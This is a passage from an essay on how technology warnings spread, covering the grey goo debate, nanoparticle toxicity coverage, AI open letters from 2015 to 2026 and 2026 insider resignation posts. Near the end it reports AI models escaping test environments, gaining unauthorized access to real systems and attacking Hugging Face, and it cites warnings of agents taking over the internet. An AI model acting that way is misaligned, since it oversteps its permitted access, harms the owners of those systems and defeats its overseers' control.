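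Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machine would hold whole reactive molecules in the right position and let them react by ordinary chemistry. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) already do something similar without fingers. Smalley accepted the comparison but wrote that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most other materials of modern technology. He concluded that a replicator would have to be either a water-based life-form, with all the weaknesses of one, or a machine that used a kind of chemistry nobody had discovered.

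Drexler said the second kind was possible. In his scheme, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry environment, and keeping them apart until needed would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He doubted that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

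Neither man proved his case. Drexler had calculations but no working device, and Smalley gave reasons to expect failure but did not show that every possible design must fail. Smalley did not deny that molecular machines can copy themselves, as living cells do. His objection applies most strongly to the omnivorous, nearly indestructible replicator in the grey goo scenario, because that machine would have to carry out far more kinds of chemistry than a cell does.

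Both also had interests at stake. Smalley had campaigned for a decade for public funding for nanotechnology and thought that talk of its dangers threatened support for it. His last letter accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read the best 30 of the essays they had been asked to write beforehand. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. Thirty essays by keen students are weak evidence of what the public believed, but they suggest that the idea had spread well beyond *Wired*'s readers.

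Six months later Drexler gave up the scenario himself, though not for Smalley's reasons. He and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that factories the size of a desktop printer could do molecular manufacturing more simply and efficiently than free-roaming replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building such a replicator. The Foresight Institute announced the paper to the press in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He wrote that the laws of physics did not forbid it, but that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology in a competitive world. The *Washington Post* had said nearly the same in 1987. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* quotes him as saying that his proposal does not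 include a "universal assembler", a machine that could make anything, and points out that *Engines of Creation* had already acknowledged limits on what the technology could build.

Drexler's retreat concerns accidents. It gives no comfort about someone who builds a replicator on purpose, which would remain possible if the chemistry worked.

He regretted not describing the printer-sized factory sooner, because nobody pictures a machine like that swarming across a field. He also blamed the alliteration in "grey goo", and thought the scenario would have had a lower profile if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". There is a little evidence for this. In 2000 Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the first attempt to quantify the danger, suggested "global ecophagy" as a more proper term, but newspapers kept writing about goo.

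### The warning about particles

The second warning, about toxic nanoparticles, did not depend on any new invention. A nanoparticle is usually defined as a particle less than about 100 nanometers across. Materials can behave differently at that size, which is why manufacturers want them, but it also means that a substance that is harmless in larger pieces may be harmful as nanoparticles. Such particles are much smaller than human cells and may be able to enter them. Some researchers hoped to use them to carry medicines into the brain, but particles that can do this might also carry poisons there.

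Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon, raised a more specific fear. Some are long, thin and stiff, like asbestos fibers, and asbestos causes cancer partly because the body's cleaning cells cannot swallow fibers longer than themselves. By August 2002, before *Prey* came out, the *New York Times* had quoted a Rice University professor's warning that nanotubes could become "the next asbestos". The article began with the grey goo debate before moving on to the particles, so grey goo at least helped the less exciting subject get into the newspaper.

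In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's leading bodies for science and engineering, reported on both hazards. They considered self-replicating machines too distant to concern regulators, but they were much more worried about nanoparticles. *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks* (Friedman and Egolf, 2011) reports that the two bodies recommended suspending the use of nanoparticles in sunscreens and cosmetics until researchers knew more. The US National Academies concluded in 2005 that not all nanomaterials would be benign, and in 2009 they found serious weaknesses in the government's plan for studying the risks.

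Evidence that some nanoparticles are toxic accumulated slowly. In March 2004 the scientist Eva Oberdörster announced that buckyballs had caused brain damage in fish. In 2008 a British and American team reported that one type of carbon nanotube caused reactions in mice like those caused by asbestos. The team had put the nanotubes into the animals' abdomens, so the experiment showed that the fibers could do harm once they reached sensitive tissue, but not how many a worker would inhale or how many of those would reach such tissue. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one kind of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others. The warning therefore correctly singled out particular materials, since nanoparticles vary too much to be judged as a group.

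### Which warning got more coverage

Whether the warning about grey goo spread further than the one about toxic nanoparticles depends on which newspapers one counts. Friedman and Egolf searched 29 newspapers and two wire services in the United States, Britain and Ireland for 2000 to 2009, and found 367 articles that discussed health or environmental risks of nanotechnology. Health risks came up in 270 of them, and runaway technology, including grey goo and self-replicating robots, came up in 105. Grey goo got much more attention in Britain, where 41% of the articles mentioned it, than in the United States, where 9% did.

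Friedman and Egolf also looked for events that several newspapers had covered at once. These are the ones that bear most directly on the two warnings:

| Event | Articles |
|---|---|
| Prince Charles's concerns, and replies to them (April 2003) | 6 |
| Buckyballs and brain damage in fish (March 2004) | 6 |
| Prince Charles's own article, and replies to it (July 2004) | 8 |
| Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report (July 2004) | 7 |
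| Nanotubes and asbestos-like effects (May 2008) | 7 |

By this measure, a technical study of mice did slightly better than the Prince's first intervention. But the sample contained no British tabloids, and ETC says it was tabloids that put grey goo on front pages. The search also excluded editorials and letters, where people were likely to argue about the Prince.

Alison Anderson and colleagues (2005) studied a wider range of British newspapers, ten dailies and eight Sundays, from 2003 and 2004 and found relatively little coverage of risks. Friedman and Egolf report that the Prince's comments on grey goo appeared in 39 of the 344 articles (11%), and that the tone was often humorous or political, as in stories about celebrities. Safety issues appeared in 9%, mostly in the quality papers. Someone who read only a tabloid was therefore more likely to read about grey goo than about toxic nanoparticles,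 while a reader of the *Guardian* or the *Financial Times* could have learned about both.

Neither warning got much space. The 367 articles averaged about 1.2 per publication per year, and only 4% were on a front page. A rough search of the same newspapers for "nanotechnology" alone found more than 6,200 articles. Over half of the articles on health risks mentioned a danger without specifying it. About two-thirds of all the risk articles reported a single event, after which the subject usually disappeared from the news. Grey goo was a single image that people could remember, while the warning about particles was spread across unconnected studies of fish, mice, sunscreen and silver.

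Corrections spread no better. Drexler's retreat in June 2004 is not among the ten events that Friedman and Egolf list as having drawn a cluster of articles. Some newspapers did report it, but not always coherently. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had him saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, warning of powerful new weapons.

Actual harm to people did not guarantee coverage either. In August 2009 researchers reported that two workers had died and five had become seriously ill at a Chinese paint factory that used nanoparticles. None of the American newspapers in the study mentioned it, though the *Telegraph* and Reuters did. The case is weak evidence that nanoparticles kill, because paint workers also breathe in other harmful substances, but it involved human victims more directly than anything the Prince had said. Friedman and Egolf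 suspect that editors did not cover it because it was an industrial accident in China involving a technology few readers knew.

In December 2006, thirty years after the Cambridge hearings, the city council of Berkeley, California, also a university city, decided to regulate businesses that made or used nanoparticles. Friedman and Egolf found six articles about the decision. Local politics can make a warning concrete, but evidently that is not enough to make it widely known.

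### How few people were listening

In July 2004, more than a year after the grey goo headlines, Prince Charles cited Royal Society research in which only 29% of the British public recognized the word "nanotechnology". Those who did were generally positive about the technology. By comparison, almost everyone in New Zealand had known about Y2K. Grey goo was well known to people who read about science or enjoyed Crichton's novels, and it is easy to mistake their familiarity for everyone's.

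Other surveys in Britain and the United States also found that people knew little about the technology and worried little about it. When pollsters gave people some information, more expected the benefits to outweigh the risks than expected the reverse, although a large minority gave no opinion. Swiss laypeople saw more risk than experts working for companies in Switzerland and Germany, but those experts had an interest in the technology's success.

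In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009), information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits did not bring Americans with different cultural values closer to agreement. As Friedman and Egolf summarize it, people who were wary of technology in general were less likely to have heard of nanotechnology and more likely to react against information about it. People who liked technology tended to find reasons for optimism in the same facts. The early surveys may therefore have looked favorable partly because the people most inclined to object had not yet heard of nanotechnology.

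In 2009, Nick Pidgeon and colleagues held discussion workshops in both countries. The participants stayed mainly interested in the benefits even after hearing a range of views on the risks. This result is compatible with the finding above, because a group can remain hopeful on average while its members' opinions diverge. Pidgeon and colleagues thought people lacked a story connecting nanoparticles to their own lives, and that a single well-publicized accident could supply one.

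## Open letters on AI, 2015 to 2026

The organizers of open letters on AI plan for publicity, whereas grey goo became famous through an unplanned mixture of a novel, a prince and tabloid headlines. The organizers write a short text, collect well-known names before releasing it, and pick a day when reporters are likely to be interested. Eleven biologists did much the same in 1974, but they were writing mainly to other scientists. Organizers of the AI letters also want to reach governments, companies and ordinary readers, and most let anyone sign.

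### Two letters from 2015

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, and on January 11 it published an open letter calling for more research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Elon Musk and dozens of other conference attendees signed it. The first 70 or so signatories also included the physicist Stephen Hawking and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (CSER, 2015), a notice from a Cambridge research center whose own founders had signed. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed coverage in 13 outlets, from the BBC to *Industry Week*.

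The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) made a demand so mild that hardly anyone could object to it, and it gave readers nothing to decide. The scientists who asked for a committee on recombinant DNA in 1973 had the same difficulty, but they had no one as famous as Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking to interest reporters. The counter on the 2015 letter shows 11,251 signatures.

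The institute helped to organize a second letter that July, this one calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control". AP (2015) quoted the signers' prediction that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and mentioned critics who thought robots on the battlefield could save lives. AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented the letter at a press conference during a large AI meeting in Buenos Aires.

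Experts were the first to sign the 2015 open letter on AI weapons because the organizers had approached them, and the public followed once the letter was in the news. On July 28, AP reported 700 researchers and more than 600 other signatories. A day later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported more than 1,700 researchers and 11,000 others. The researchers' share of the list had fallen from over half to about 13%.

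The signatories included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organizations, DeepMind's chief executive and 21 of his staff. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) noted that much of the coverage was about Musk, Hawking, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky. None of the five had become famous for AI research. Editors evidently cared more about a signatory's fame than about expertise in AI.

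### The pause letter and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The institute's letter asking for a six-month pause is dated March 22, but news stories about it appeared on March 29, about two weeks after the release.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is about 600 words long. The signers ask whether we should let machines flood the world with propaganda, and whether we should automate away all jobs, develop minds that might replace us and "risk loss of control of our civilization". They ask laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refuse. They also want new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days later, explained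 that the letter did not propose halting all AI research or withdrawing products already on sale.

GPT-4 helped the letter by giving its demand a limit, so anyone could understand what the laboratories would have to stop doing. The organizers also cited two reports on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. Many readers had already tried ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. They could also see companies competing, since Microsoft's chief executive had announced that "a race starts today" when he launched a search engine based on the same technology.

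A comparison with 2015 helps to separate the effect of the pause letter's timing from that of its signatories. Musk, Wozniak and Russell had all signed a letter from the same institute eight years earlier. If their names had been enough, the 2015 letters should have done about as well. The weapons letter eventually gathered 20,171 signatures, according to Stop Killer Robots, and the pause letter had more than twice as many within two months. The institute's counter has since shown 31,810 for the pause letter, probably excluding names it could not verify, but even that is over 50% more than the weapons letter received.

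GPT-4 accounts for only part of the increase. The institute was better known by 2023, and in 2015 a letter demanding a stop to something had already drawn more signatures than one demanding research.

Coverage of the letter still led with the famous names. Fortune (2023) opened its report with Musk and Wozniak. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* put them ahead of Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) named Bengio first, but it came from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. The names also attracted other signatories. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he told Struckman and Kupiec that it had "a potential for public impact" because of who else was signing.

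### Why researchers signed

A large majority of the early signatories who replied to Struckman and Kupiec did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, though readers of the coverage might have assumed that thousands of experts expected machines to take over. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Moshe Vardi, who wanted people to deal with the dangers already present.

The letter's signatories wanted the attention of AI companies, regulators and the public. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to slow down, since no company could easily do so alone while its rivals continued. Others were thinking of regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, thought the letter was the only way to get so much press coverage.

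Their fears varied even more. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs. Several talked about convincing falsehoods, phishing emails, people's attachment to chatbots, or the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry that the workers who moderate disturbing content are poorly paid. Only a few put extinction first. One of them, the programmer James Koppel, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

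The signatories all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and the letter was broad enough that people could sign it for that reason alone. Two of its four opening questions concern propaganda and jobs, which someone could worry about without believing that machines would ever escape control. This breadth made it easy to collect signatures, but reporters who wrote that experts feared a catastrophe misrepresented many of the signatories, even though parts of the letter did warn of one.

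### One sentence on extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organizers wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared this concern. A researcher who worries in private may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but speaking up is easier once she knows that eminent colleagues have signed and that everyone else knows it too.

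The sentence names a hazard but gives no probability, date or remedy. Both people who wanted a pause and people racing to build the technology could sign it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both won the Turing Award for work on which modern AI depends. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.

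The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn". The *New York Times* replaced the scientists with "Industry Leaders", and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) also named executives. Scientists often warn about dangers, but chief executives rarely say that their own industry might cause human extinction, and both newsrooms seem to have decided that this was the surprising part.

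Short statements are also more likely to be repeated in full. Most of a long message gets lost in retelling, as in the triclosan chains, and coverage of the pause letter focused on Musk and the six-month pause rather than on audits and liability. The *Times* and DW both printed the one-sentence statement in full, although DW pointed out that its preamble was more than twice as long.

### From scientists to celebrities, unions and rivals

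The Future of Life Institute published another statement, 30 words long, in October 2025. Its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the extinction statement, this one proposes a remedy. It does not specify the hazard, so people could sign because they feared extinction, unemployment or an offense against God.

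The signatories were correspondingly varied. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) names Hinton and Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, an adviser to the pope, the musician will.i.am, and Prince Harry and Meghan. In 2003, newspapers had reported that Harry's father feared grey goo, which he later denied. Harry's position is much harder to misreport because he signed a fixed text. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, after checking email addresses and filtering out spam and duplicates.

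*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, released in March 2026, sets out principles for keeping people in charge of AI. Its most prominent supporters are the roughly 40 organizations listed on its page, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. A union can bring a warning to its members directly, without relying on press coverage. It is unclear whether this worked, because the Future of Life Institute, one of the endorsers, keeps the signature count hidden.

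The Center for AI Safety organized a different kind of text that November. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses one company, Anthropic, of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. Its signers say that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has weakened its safety pledges, and "is not a safe AI company". The statement acknowledges in its preamble that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but argues that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who run Anthropic, had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

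Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the statement appeared on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Signatories include Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist; Nate Soares, who leads a research institute concerned with AI extinction; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and George Church, the geneticist who thought the recombinant DNA debate had ignored deliberate misuse.

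Such people may have been able to agree partly because the statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that someone who dislikes regulation can endorse. According to Constantin, the Center's own announcement accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Verdon's allies would probably have been less willing to sign a statement that made that charge.

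| Letter | What signers wanted | Prominent signatories | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | More research on safe and useful AI | Hawking, Musk, DeepMind's founders | 11,251 |
| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons | Hawking, Musk, Wozniak | 20,171 |
| Pause, March 2023 | Six months without training anything beyond GPT-4 | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio | 31,810, or over 50,000 before checks |
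| Extinction, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei | Over 350 at launch |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until it is safe and the public agrees | Hinton, Bannon, Prince Harry | 134,015 |
| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | Human control of AI | Unions, churches, campaign groups | Hidden |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Rejection of the company's claim to be safe | Pinker, Church, Verdon | Over 1,000 in six days |

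The last column is a poor measure of reach. The extinction statement has the smallest number because its organizers sought the most impressive names rather than the most names, yet it was major news around the world. The superintelligence statement has also had over a year to collect signatures, while the statement on Anthropic has had less than three weeks.

The statement on Anthropic started slowly, although it had famous signatories, a well-timed launch and a company to be angry with, which Berger and Milkman's results suggest should help. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reported about 430 signatures by the second evening, whereas the weapons letter had over 12,000 at the same stage. People may hesitate to sign an accusation against a named company, and the quarrel is hard to follow without knowing what Anthropic had promised. The statement may also have had to compete with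 the share sale for news coverage.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A committee of Britain's House of Lords objected more mildly. It accepted that a catastrophe was possible, but called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and child abuse images. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, adds that people in rich countries choose which fears count as urgent, while people in poorer countries are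 already being harmed.

Critics had some reason to feel slighted by the pause letter. The first work cited in its notes is a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender later co-wrote an article urging people to focus on the real harms of AI instead of "end-of-humanity hype". The Center for AI Safety seems to have expected this objection, because it said in its May 2023 press release that addressing the harms people already suffer was crucial.

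Some critics suspect that talk of extinction benefits the AI industry, because a technology that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors like powerful products. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into two claims, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that the hype then draws effort away from present harms. A simpler explanation for the first is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. The second does not necessarily follow, since AI companies also worry about present harms that could damage their brands. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current problems.

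In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction make readers care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in quality of writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

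The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also made people think it slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

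One result did favor the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction it just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051, where the threshold is 0.05). Hoes and Gilardi then asked the same question in the third study, with 4,800 participants, and found an increase of 0.11 points. The P value they report for it, 0.45, implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true effect probably lay within

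0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or roughly −0.2 to +0.4.

The larger study therefore almost rules out a drop as big as the one in the second study. For individual readers, the distraction hypothesis looks wrong, or at least the effect is too small to matter much.

Participants in the experiments could rate every danger as highly as they liked, while a minister, a foundation or a newspaper has limited time, money or space. Participants also answered straight after reading, and the control group saw no news. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction takes the place of another story. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, regulation and the public agenda. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think that influential governance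 agendas make documented harms less visible. Testing this would require tracking budgets and laws before and after the letters, and comparing them with what would have happened without the letters.

### What the letters changed

The research letter of January 2015 was the mildest of the letters and had the clearest result. Stop Killer Robots reported that four days after the letter, Musk announced a $10 million gift, to be distributed by the institute, for the kind of research the letter recommended. However, he had attended the conference in Puerto Rico and might have given the money without any letter.

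Effects on law are much harder to show. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he and his colleagues meant the weapons letter to "help move the UN talks along". Those talks had begun before the letter and were still going on without a ban when the pause letter appeared eight years later. Government attention did increase quickly in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* describes extinction as a topic in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in the months before Britain held an international AI Safety Summit that November. The two letters of that spring probably helped, because they gave politicians a list of respectable people who shared the worry. But ChatGPT had come out only months earlier, and governments would have been discussing AI anyway.

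Companies did not pause. Musk founded xAI in the same year he signed the letter calling for a pause. Peter Reiner, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, believed that companies had slowed somewhat, but he admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone without the letter. The executives who signed the extinction statement had promised nothing and continued to build more powerful systems. No government has enacted the proposed ban on superintelligence.

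The evidence on public opinion is weak, partly because the organizers used polls as publicity. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but that poll came out before the statement, so it cannot be evidence of the statement's effect. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released alongside the superintelligence statement, 5% of Americans supported the current state of "unregulated development", 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe.

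Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed on the basis of the first result that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support this, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first, and others may have had no opinion. The 64% majority is closer to a measure of support for the statement, but one poll taken at the launch can't show whether the letter changed anyone's mind. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence that such news can change minds, though they didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

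The effect of the statement on Anthropic could be tested immediately, because investors were deciding whether to buy the company's shares. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, a newsletter from the statement's organizers, that the sale raised more than $81 billion, the most ever. Large investors had presumably made up their minds before November 18, so a launch timed to attract reporters may have come too late to influence buyers.

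## Warnings posted by AI insiders in 2026: similar claims, very different reach

Two of the most widely viewed AI warnings of 2026 each had a single author, unlike open letters, which get their authority from a list of names. In February the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay on X, "Something Big Is Happening", which reportedly drew more than 80 million views. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread passed 150 million in September. Two comparable posts reached far fewer people. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter, posted the same week as Shumer's essay, got about 1 million views, and Jan Leike's post explaining why he left OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg. All four authors worked in AI and posted on the same platform, so their posts are easier to compare than a journal letter and a city hearing.

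### What the four authors wrote

Leike, the most senior of the three who resigned, had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. He had a new job at Anthropic by the end of the month. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the line he quotes, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", is a complaint about one company's priorities. It is alarming only to someone who already knows what the safety team was for.

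Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023. His work there included defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and "one of the first AI safety cases" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. His letter was hard to sum up in a headline. It had four footnotes and ended with a poem, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked it at length. He wrote that he was proud of his work, and Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* mentions his concern about "sycophancy", chatbots' tendency to flatter users. The closest he came to an accusation was a remark, quoted by The American Bazaar, about how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions".

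Shumer ran a startup that built products on other companies' models and did not work for a leading AI company. He addressed his essay to friends and relatives outside the industry. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job and that lawyers, accountants and other office workers would soon have the same experience. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had not yet taken the coronavirus seriously. He advised readers to pay for the best AI tools, practice with them every day and save some money. He was mainly warning about jobs, so his essay is only partly comparable to the other three posts.

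*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, reported that Coxon was 27 and had worked on training models, not on safety. He had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic, the latter according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. But readers could understand his claim that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030 without knowing anything about either company.

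| Post | Reported views | Main danger | Author's position | Known cost to the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | OpenAI neglects safety | Joint head of a safety team | Left a senior job, soon found another |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in two days | Several connected crises | Head of a safeguards team | Left his job |
| Shumer, February 2026 | Over 80 million | AI replaces office workers | Startup founder | None |
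| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million in five days | AI kills everyone | Researcher, four months at Anthropic | Left his job and lost unvested shares |

Senior authors did not reach more people. The two who had led safety teams reached the fewest, and the newest employee reached the most. A warning could also spread without personal sacrifice, since Shumer gave up nothing. His total probably overstates his readership more than the others' totals do, because his essay was several thousand words long and many of the people counted must have scrolled past it.

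### Coxon's first five days

Coxon seems to have prepared his announcement. According to paddo, skeptics found that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Doyle (2026), in *Will AI kill us all?*, also mentions that Coxon had spoken to the *Journal*, but the exact times come from paddo's blog. A simple reading is that he gave one newspaper the story early, as people with an announcement often do, though some people took the timing as proof of a coordinated campaign. Sharma, who had written for his colleagues, apparently didn't give a newspaper his story in advance.

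By the next morning, two serving colleagues had publicly agreed with Coxon. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger called Coxon "correct" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that researchers could only nudge AI systems toward better behavior, and that companies kept building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

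Axios wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". It suggested that his number had such an effect outside the industry because most people there hear a 10% chance of doom as they would hear the same estimate of disaster from an airline's head of safety. Among AI researchers, the figure can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented.

On September 9, Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on Fox News, and PBS News Hour covered the resignation that evening, when the post had over 70 million views. The Daily Wire (2026), which dismissed the affair as hysteria, also noted stories in *Variety*, *TIME* and NBC News. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

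The same day, Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months short of the six required for any of his shares to vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually do so.

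More senior people then joined in. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

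Amodei agreed with Coxon only in part. Coxon had been open to a temporary ban, but Amodei wrote in the essay setting out his plan that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should decide what to do about it. That seems right, since Coxon had objected to launching such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", and Amodei's plan let Anthropic set its own pace.

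The order of events rules out some explanations for the spread. The post had about 115 million views when Axios reported on the lost shares and 150 million on the afternoon of September 10, two days before Amodei's essay. If the total on the morning of September 13 was 169 million, then

115 / 169 ≈ 68% of the views came before the news about the shares had time to circulate, and

150 / 169 ≈ 89% came before Amodei responded.

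Hubinger and Marks responded early enough that they could have helped the thread spread, but they may have responded because it was already getting so much attention.

### Explanations for the difference

Journalists offered several reasons why people listened this time. Forlini and her editor pointed to what had happened that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Coxon cited that attack as a "warning shot", an example that Leike and Sharma did not have.

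The incident probably made his claim more believable, but it was not enough on its own to make it spread. The July letter from AI company employees also came after the escape of OpenAI's models, and its signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, had far more authority than one researcher. The letter still drew much less attention, perhaps because its request for pacing tools was unexciting.

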